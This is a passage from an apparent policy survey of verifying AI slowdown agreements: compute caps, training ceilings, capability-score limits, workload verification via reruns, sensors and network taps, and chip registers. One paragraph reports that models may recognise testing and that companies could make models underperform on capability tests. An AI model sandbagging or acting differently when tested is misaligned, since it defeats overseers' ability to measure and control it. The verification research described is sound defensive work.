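| Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | No | None | AI research labour | Every chip, and which model ran on it |
| Outside approval before a large training run | Yes | Set by whoever approves the run | Training compute | The safeguards, and the absence of unapproved runs |
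| Monthly limit on estimated risk | Yes | Chosen by the company | Whatever the company must cut to meet the limit | The risk estimate, and any cut that follows |

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit, for example 1% existential risk per month, the best rule if independent assessors can apply it well. But a government could more easily misuse a subjective risk estimate than a compute share to punish a company it disliked. Leicht likewise finds limits on inputs such as compute easy to measure and agree on, though "fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them with safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress.

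Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown needs compute accounting, and his argument applies even to rules about safeguards. A company that fails to meet the standard has to stop something, and others need to know that it has stopped. Under a waiting period, an auditor would have to rule out both unmonitored chips and the possibility that a publicly sold model was doing AI research whose results the company then used internally.

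For a short promise by a company that isn't trying hard to cheat, an audited compute report is probably more than an evaluator needs. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, an evaluator could inspect the access records for the new model and talk to the researchers, without needing to know what share of the chips served customers during those two weeks.

Lifland is right about a determined cheat, and a waiting period may need even more accurate accounts than a cap. A few extra percentage points of research compute would speed up a capped company only modestly, but a company could use them to run the forbidden model during a waiting period. Anthropic's AI-driven research used about 12% of its research and development compute during one week in July, so an unexplained 6% of all its chips could have done at least half of that work.

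The records needed for a waiting period differ from a full VCAD report, though. They must include a complete list of chips and show which model ran on each, but they must separate capabilities research from safety research only if the rule exempts safety research. Lifland and colleagues would drop such exemptions if the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. The results needn't be public either, and Lifland agrees that publication is desirable but not essential.

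Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, expect a cap to slow research immediately and a waiting period to have more effect in the long run. In Lifland and colleagues' projections, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than minimum compute shares while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are more capable. By then, a company under a constant cap might have bought enough chips to restore its old research budget. Lifland and Dean would ideally have both a cap and a waiting period, but they judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block the internal use of new models.

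## Ceilings on training operations, and what better algorithms do to them

A cap on research compute restricts everything a company's researchers do. An older and simpler idea is to restrict each frontier training run by capping the number of operations used to train any one model.

### Why operations looked like the natural limit

When *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the case for governing AI through compute, companies were buying huge numbers of chips because extra compute had reliably produced better models. Researchers had also found scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from inputs such as compute and data. A limit on training operations therefore looked like a limit on capability.

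Such a limit also has practical advantages. Before a run starts, a company knows roughly how many operations it will take, but nobody can test the model yet. Inspectors can also put an upper bound on a site's operations by counting its chips, without reading any of the company's code.

Some draft treaties would forbid training runs above a ceiling, but the best-known laws use compute thresholds only to trigger duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those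 with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

A badly chosen number does less damage in these laws than in a ceiling. If 10^25 is too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork, but a ceiling that is too low stops harmless models. The Commission can also change its threshold as algorithms improve, whereas rivals bound by a treaty would all have to agree to a change unless the treaty contained a rule for making it.

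### How fast a ceiling would have to fall

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the operations needed for a given capability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score per model, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k ln F + b.

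Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the operations needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to keep capability constant. Six is only the central estimate in a range from one to 50, which is wide mainly because k is so uncertain. An earlier estimate, which Barnett uses, was about three.

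| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after two years | H100s that could reach the two-year ceiling in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 40 |

The ceiling becomes harder to verify as it falls. Scher and Thiergart worried about groups of 5,000 chips because twenty such groups might together do a large run. After two years of sixfold gains, one group could reach the ceiling on its own in 16 days. At the top of the range, inspectors would have to find a few dozen chips.

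If the parties left the ceiling at 10^26, capability would keep rising, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 points a year to the score, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Leading models whose developers also increase compute gain 0.55. Once companies reached the ceiling, progress would therefore slow to about 55% of its former speed. This is similar to the initial effect of a deep cut in research compute under Greenblatt's formula.

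The real effect might be larger, because some new methods help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures, in which a method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A company that can't increase the size of its runs gets less from such methods, and one whose ceiling is falling gets less still. Davidson expects the correction to be small if companies measure their efficiency every few months, as he guesses they do.

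Tests on very small models do show slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains average only about 1.9 times a year, though the tests left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods. The results also suggest that an agreement to stop improving algorithms would fail to prevent most of the gains if it ignored data.

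### What the companies revealed in 2026

By late 2026, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have allowed much of the training done at the frontier. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thinks algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

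The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls it very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. He guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic delayed until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If he is right, a ceiling of 10^26 would still stop the next frontier run, even though it would have allowed most of this year's models.

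A breach would be hard to detect from outside, as Nesov's estimates show. He had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 training operations, partly by working backwards from what it costs to run them, but now thinks some took less than a third of that. Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high. Verifying an agreement would therefore require a company's records or measurements from its chips.

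In November, OpenAI published its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures for METR. They cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

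OpenAI may have increased its compute at the same time, so this is not an estimate of algorithmic progress. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent speed may not last. But the episode would also be an example of what critics of ceilings and waiting periods fear, since research continued while the runs were held up and the gains arrived together.

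The acceleration also doesn't appear in two indices of finished models' capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

### What counts towards a run

The ceiling also needs a definition of a run, including how much of reinforcement learning to count. By a common rule of thumb, producing a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Producing the model's attempts therefore takes a quarter of the operations if the company trains on all of them, and 77% if it trains on only one in ten. In the second case, a rule that counted only the operations that adjust the weights would miss most of the run.

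Companies also use existing models to write training data. The EU AI Act's preamble counts the operations spent generating this data, but it is less clear whether to count those spent training the model that wrote it. Suppose a model that took 10^27 operations to train generates data for a smaller one. Generating the data takes 10^24 operations and training the smaller model takes 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The smaller model may have inherited much of the larger one's ability, yet it is far below a ceiling of 10^26. If the rule added the larger model's training, even a simple model for a phone could exceed the ceiling, and a company that trained on data from a rival's model wouldn't know what number to add. Similarly, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the final run doesn't include all the compute behind them.

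A company could also exceed a ceiling by continuing to train an old model. Three stages of 9 × 10^25 operations would each stay under a ceiling of 10^26, but the finished model would have used 2.7 × 10^26. SB 53 addresses this by counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications as part of the original run. If a ceiling used the same rule, a company would eventually have to stop updating a model, even with safety fixes, or train a new one from scratch.

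Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. According to Nesov, halving the precision usually makes chips about twice as fast, and makes Nvidia's newer Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. An auditor who knew only the chip-hours could therefore be wrong about the number of operations by the same factor.

Counting all of a company's research compute avoids most of these disputes, since it doesn't matter which run used a chip. Dean and Larsen's 15% cap works this way.

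### Limiting loss or test scores

Pachocki's proposal would limit the result of pretraining, so better algorithms wouldn't loosen the limit. But reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. That gap is large. On Epoch AI's index, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

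Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025. Kaplan worries that a loss limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

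Companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. Mowshowitz points out that the result depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on its training data. OpenAI's test used its own code, which rivals can't see. A shared test would need text that none of the companies had trained on, and someone trustworthy to keep it secret.

A limit on capability scores would cover both stages of training. Ho and colleagues' index assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

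score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

The number a describes how sharply scores change around that difficulty. With a = 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the difficulty, 73% if its capability is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Because benchmarks of different difficulty share one scale, the index still works after models master the easy benchmarks.

The index isn't precise enough to enforce a narrow limit. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a range from 149 to 157, so a ceiling of 153 could have led to a long dispute over whether the model complied. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good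 y* compares index points to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the statistical model. A speed limit of ten points a year might therefore allow a bigger real improvement in one year than in another.

Scores are also available only after a company has trained the model. A company close to the limit would have a reason to make its model do badly, and Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that some models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. He treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. Ho and colleagues' simulations support using the index as an alarm. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed.

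### Limiting research itself

If better algorithms keep weakening a ceiling, the parties could try to slow the research that produces them, but limiting compute would only partly achieve this. Barnett studied 36 pretraining innovations from two open model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Judging by the compute their developers reported, about half would have been possible under either a cap of roughly 10^21 operations, the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or a cap of eight H100s. Eight H100s could perform 10^21 operations in less than four days. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

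Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which seems to conflict with the large delays that supporters of a research cap expect. But his figures cover only published experiments that worked, and omit failed ideas and much of the later testing at full scale. Half of the innovations may also have produced much less than half of the improvement. Frontier companies search through many ideas for the few that still work in a huge run, and that takes far more than eight chips. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would look harder for methods that need little of it. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress but not come close to stopping it.

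Scher lists 28 measures governments could use to verify a ban on some AI research, but leaves open what the ban should cover. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. For known AI companies, he prefers automated checks, such as an AI that reads a company's code and reports only apparent violations. Few human experts can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands, and Scher informally guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on the banned research to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

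One of his measures would directly help preserve a ceiling. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and reject any that used important new methods. A secret team might still discover a new method on eight chips, but the method could spread only through hidden data centres, so the ceiling on monitored runs wouldn't have to fall nearly as fast. Inspectors would need a reliable list of existing methods and access to code that companies guard closely.

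Scher considers secret data centres the hardest remaining problem. They become more useful as AI takes over research, because a hidden project would then need chips but few human experts, leaving fewer people who might reveal it. He also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

### Which limits give pacing a definite meaning

Leicht objects that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits it wouldn't bring and opponents can attack policies nobody proposed. He fears that if politicians become alarmed before anyone has worked out the details, they will choose something crude, such as shutting down one or two companies or banning new models.

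| What the agreement limits | Who could check it | How soon a breach could show | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one run | An auditor with chip records | During the run | Weaken the limit every year |
| Pretraining loss | A tester with access to the raw model | During pretraining | None in pretraining; reinforcement learning escapes it |
| Score on a capability index | An outside tester | After training, or at release | None, if the tests stay reliable |
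| Total research compute | An auditor with records for every chip | Within weeks | Capability still rises, more slowly |
| Research on new methods | Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Anywhere from days to years | Slows them directly |

An operations ceiling is initially the best answer to Leicht's objection, provided the agreement specifies how to count reinforcement learning, generated data and earlier runs. Two companies could apply the same rule and know before a run began whether it was allowed. A limit on research is the least clearly defined of the five, since even Scher doesn't say which research it would forbid. Pachocki's plan specifies when a company must stop, but the companies would still have to agree on when they understood their models well enough to continue.

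A fixed ceiling limits capability less as algorithms improve, so it needs a rule for lowering it. A fixed schedule would rest on an estimate of algorithmic progress that ranges from one to 50. The parties could instead test the best models trained under the ceiling and lower it based on the results. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a gain of 0.1 points at constant compute would mean dividing the ceiling by exp(0.1/0.168), or 1.8. Calculating the divisor separately for each Llama generation gives about 1.6 to 2.3, a much narrower range than one to 50. The ceiling would always lag, because it would come down only after a better model existed. Companies would also have a reason to hold back results that would lower their own ceiling, so outside testers would need access to unreleased models.

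## Checking what ran on a data centre's chips

An inspector standing beside a rack of computers can learn almost nothing about what they are computing, not even whether it is training or inference. Workload verification uses technical checks to test whether the chips did the work their owner declared. Without it, an inspector has to rely on the owner's records.

### Snapshots, records and reruns

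Much of the later work builds on a scheme designed for large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The scheme assumes an opponent who will cheat only if they can hide it.

In this scheme, each chip pauses briefly at random moments and saves a snapshot of the model weights it has in memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only part of the model. The owner keeps the snapshot, and the chip stores a hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the owner can't swap in another snapshot later.

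The developer also keeps a record of every run, including its settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights saved along the way (checkpoints). To test the record, an inspector trains from one checkpoint on the listed data and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the record has 1,000 segments between checkpoints, rerunning 20 takes 2% of the original computation. If a tenth of the segments are false, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 2%, so random reruns need to be combined with other safeguards.

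Shavit suggests two safeguards. Every run would have to start from random weights produced by a known procedure, which would stop a developer from presenting the second half of a long run as a short new one. The developer would also have to submit a hash of the settings and data before training, when nobody can know what the weight snapshots will contain. This second safeguard is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during the run.

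Nobody had a provably secure version of this test in 2023. Researchers had already forged records that passed earlier versions, and a state might spend more on a forgery than on the run. The inspectors have one advantage, because the developer has to submit the record before finding out which tests they will use.

### How many chips to inspect

If 1% of the chips did forbidden work, checking 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The size of the fleet hardly affects this result. The table applies the same calculation to a fleet equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, the estimate for OpenAI.

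| Share of chips doing forbidden work | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one | Time those chips would need for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 17 days |
| 1% | 299 | 170 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.7 years |

Using fewer chips makes a run harder to find but also makes it longer, which gives inspectors more chances to detect it. If they checked 300 chips a month, the probability of missing the 170-day run five times in a row would be less than one in a million.

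To expose a forbidden run, an inspected chip must also have saved a snapshot while working on it. In Shavit's example, chips save one every ten days on average, so a chip used for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one, and a chip used for a week has a 50% chance. If a week-long run used 1% of the fleet, checking 300 chips would therefore detect it 78% of the time. A very short frontier run is easier to detect because it needs so many chips. If a company used its whole fleet for 41 hours, about 16% of the chips would hold a snapshot of the run, and checking 20 chips would find one 97% of the time.

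Those figures apply to a ban, under which any snapshot of the run is evidence of a breach. Under a ceiling, a snapshot from early in the run doesn't prove a breach, since the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size of the ceiling. Inspectors who want to catch smaller breaches can set their threshold at half the agreed ceiling.

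Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding any run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of checks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the forbidden run. If better algorithms meant the ceiling on training runs had to fall to a sixth of its level in a year, inspectors would need to make about six times as many checks.

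All of this assumes that every chip is on the list the inspectors choose from, and that a false record fails the test. If a false record passes half the time, the chance of catching the run can't rise much above half no matter how many chips the inspectors check, because all the run's chips share the same record.

### Six layers of evidence

A government might not want to rely on one such test for its security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, describes six largely independent layers of evidence.

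| Layer | What it observes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of the models, data and code on each chip | Chips that resist tampering by their owner, and suppliers that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted, and software that can match the traffic to declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Honest meters, and reruns of declared work on secured chips |
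| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Employees who are willing and able to report |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts, and contradictions between them | Accomplices who can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and data from hacked systems | Each state's own agencies |

According to the paper, a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but the layers also cover one another's gaps. For example, a power meter can show that a data centre was busy for 100 hours, but not which model it ran. If rerunning the declared jobs accounts for 94 of those hours, an inspector knows that six are unexplained. Reruns can't reveal what happened in those six hours, but employees may know.

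If three independent layers each miss a breach half the time, all three will miss it one time in eight. Taps and sensors in the same building aren't fully independent, though, because a government that controls the building can try to defeat both. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence agencies are valuable partly because defeating them takes different methods.

In an encouraging laboratory test of the sensor layer, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU (an AI chip) with a coil around the supply wire. A program learned what the current looked like while the chip was idle or doing inference, then raised an alarm at anything else, so it didn't need examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording in which the chip was training, including training disguised in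 five ways. When the operator alternated between hidden training and declared inference, the program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off sustained alarms on thousands of chips, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated ones, but someone would have to test this on a large cluster.

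The reference recording is a more serious problem. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning what permitted work looks like, the monitor may later miss hidden training without showing any fault. The verifier would need to make the recording itself or have an independent way to check what the chip was doing at the time.

### Results that don't quite match

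Honest reruns seldom reproduce a result exactly, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and during training the small differences build up from step to step.

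Shavit proposes that the rerun pass if its weights match the recorded ones within a small tolerance, set according to the expected noise and the length of the segment. Honest developers will fail if the tolerance is too tight, while a loose one could let forged records pass. Shorter segments accumulate less noise but require more checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes.

The alternative is to remove the differences. For inference, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers deterministic replication, which means making a rerun give exactly the same result. A system called Verde does this across several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the calculations and using more precise numbers, which take longer to compute with.

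A different kind of mismatch arises when chips repeat calculations to save memory, because the declared count may leave out the repeats. Rerunning the declared code includes them, so a verifier can measure how much chip time the job needs and compare the total with the sensor readings.

That comparison leaves room for hidden work if the declared code is inefficient. Suppose a job could run at 35% of the chips' peak speed, but the company reports only 15%. An efficient version would have used less than half the chip time, and either poor engineering or hidden work could account for the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating a job's best achievable efficiency and expected power draw as open research problems.

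### Checking without seeing the secrets

A developer won't hand its weights and training data to a rival's inspectors. Shavit proposed that both sides build a small cluster of computers they trust and disconnect it from every network. The developer would first submit only hashes of its records. When an inspector chose a segment of the training run to check, the developer would load the real data into the cluster. The cluster would rerun the segment and report only whether it passed. It could also check the finished model against agreed tests.

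The difficulty is building a computer that two hostile governments both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends giving this work a much lower priority. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing the visible layout. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

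Cankaya instead lets each side use its own machines in a sealed environment inside the owner's data centre:

1. Network taps copy the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers and calculate hashes of it. Only the hashes leave the site.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them.
3. The data goes into the sealed environment, where each side's machines check it against the hashes and rerun the work.
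4. The machines determine whether the work was inference or training, and whether the model was an approved one.
5. A result leaves only if both sides' machines agree.

Each side can watch everything the other's devices send, because a fibre splitter copies the optical signal. The simplest splitters consist of glass fused to glass, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope. Both sides need to trust only these optical parts and the enclosures. Guards or cameras would still have to prevent anyone from rewiring the system.

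A mismatch in such a system could mean cheating, a software fault, or a cosmic ray flipping one bit of memory. Treating every mismatch as a breach would soon destroy the agreement, but the deterrent would weaken if the parties dismissed them all as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to learn the usual faults through testing and agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches. The parties would also limit the number of faults allowed, because a rigged device could leak one bit of secret information with each deliberate fault.

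Cankaya guesses that governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. These figures are targets, and the actual cost is unknown because nobody has built the full system yet.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed environment. They show mathematically that a computer performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret data that went into it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a particular model, then proves that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules.

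Proofs of a model's output have become much faster to produce. Earlier systems could take hundreds of seconds to prove one response from a model with billions of weights. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a proving speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 34 billion operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an H100 could in principle generate about 12,000 tokens in the time it takes to prove 110.

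Proving a response could therefore take about 100 times as much computing as producing it, though the ratio is probably lower because real servers fall short of 12,000 tokens a second. Even at that ratio, a verifier who asked for proof of one response in 1,000 would add only about 10% to the company's computing, and one in 10,000 would add 1%. The company would have to commit to all its responses before learning which ones the verifier had chosen.

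A proof that a response came from an approved model doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. Cankaya's taps or Kimpson's sensors would still be needed to check that. FlashProve also covers inference, not training, and a training run involves far more computation than a single response.

### Inference only, or training as well

Verifiers will probably be able to check inference before they can check training, so an agreement could begin by allowing only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as confirming that monitored chips run only approved models. This would support a complete pause in training. Training verification would check that runs follow agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations, so that some training could continue. The verification plan in *AI 2040*, a set of proposals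 also known as Plan A, recommends starting with inference only and adding verified training later.

Inference is easier to check than training because an approved model's weights don't change. In training they change at every step, so the verifier has to follow a long chain of checkpoints and allow for noise between each one and the next. For inference, the verifier can have the owner commit to one set of weights and one version of the code, then reproduce a million tokens of output from about two megabytes of data. A large training run would exceed the data or computing limits needed for these inference checks by a factor of at least a million.

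The inference-only rule also restricts reinforcement learning. Producing the model's attempts is inference, but after the first update to the weights, the model is no longer the approved one. Like any other limit, the rule would fail if a company trained on hidden chips.

Lui sees some use in inference-only verification but warns against betting all or most of the available technical and political effort on it. One reason for caution is that a complete ban on training is among the strictest limits anyone has proposed. It would stop small experiments and much safety research as well as frontier runs. Governments that would accept a ceiling or a cap on research compute might reject a ban, and inference checks alone can't show that a company is keeping to a ceiling. A pause also has to end, and if nobody had developed training verification by then, the parties would have to extend the ban or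 allow training they couldn't check.

Since *AI 2040* also includes verified training, the disagreement is mainly about how much to invest in it now. Inspectors could also combine the two methods. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under a research cap, ordinary customer service and safeguards against misuse take up 62% of compute, and nearly all of that is inference. Inspectors could use the simpler checks on those chips and confine training to a few closely watched sites. Someone would still have to judge whether a training job was safety research or capabilities research, because rerunning the job can confirm which code and data the company used but not why.

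Finishing the inference tools first seems reasonable, because they would be useful under either kind of agreement. But researchers would have to work on training verification at the same time for it to be ready when a pause ended.

### What works in late 2026

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) estimated that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Since then, engineers have begun to test parts of a verification system on real hardware.

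Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The reruns use DiFR, a method that measures how far a model's output diverges from a trusted reference, allowing for small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on wiping chips' memory to remove anything hidden there. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more convincing than a developer's own demonstration.

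The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems. David (in Somerville) recommends Tom Milton's 23 October interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, as a better introduction to the technology than his own survey.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. The ratings assume that whoever runs the models cooperates, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state running the models.

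*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gave a similar assessment of the six layers in 2025. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work need relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The pilots are part of that progress, but a rack holds at most a few dozen chips, and a frontier run may use 100,000.

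Rival US companies could begin sooner, since an auditor with legal powers can compare job logs, interview staff and rerun selected work while the data centres stay on. If rival states agreed to stop training immediately, they would probably have to shut the data centres down, as David concludes, and could reopen them once the new tools were ready. A shutdown would stop research, but it would also stop serving customers and guarding against misuse, which together use about a quarter of compute in Dean and Larsen's example without a cap.

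The parties might avoid a complete shutdown by splitting large data centres into smaller, disconnected groups of chips. Shavit suggests something similar for chips exempt from monitoring, but leaves open how inspectors would confirm the wiring. A group of 5,000 H100s could keep serving customers but would need 19 months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. If algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, the same group could train an equally capable model in about three months. Splitting data centres would therefore be a temporary measure while engineers finished the better checks.

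AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown is already workable. One objection from sceptics is that countries would refuse checks that might leak trade secrets. Shutting a data centre down avoids this problem, because an inspector can confirm that the power is off without seeing any code. But a shutdown also stops every service the data centre provides, and governments would have to decide whether the danger justified that loss.

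## Tracking AI chips and building limits into them

Inspectors can check the work in a data centre only if they know that the site exists and how many chips it holds. Tracking chips from the factory onwards is one way to find out. Governments could also require hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to a chip to report or restrict its use. The United States is already developing some of these tools to keep AI chips out of China. That work attracts money and engineers to the problem but gives China good reason to distrust the tools.

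### Why chips are easier to count than algorithms

Chips are easier to track than training methods because they are physical goods and very few companies can make the best ones. A researcher who changes jobs can take a better training method along in memory, and nobody can tell how many people know it. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. TSMC depends on equipment from companies such as Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest circuit patterns. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that governments locate chips at the factory or through an initial declaration, then keep them under watch.

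A register would give each chip a serial number and record its factory, buyer and site, every later transfer, and finally its destruction. An inspector might want to witness the destruction, since an owner could report a working chip as scrap. The entries should balance:

chips made = chips at declared sites + chips in storage or transit + chips destroyed + chips missing.

Suppose factories have made 10 million AI chips and the register accounts for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips. If one party held them all and they were as fast as H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The register would have to be more than 99% complete to rule out that run by counting alone.

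The count also has to begin at the factory, because Nvidia's sales records wouldn't include the AI chips that Google and Amazon design. TSMC manufactures chips for all three companies.

### Chips already outside any record

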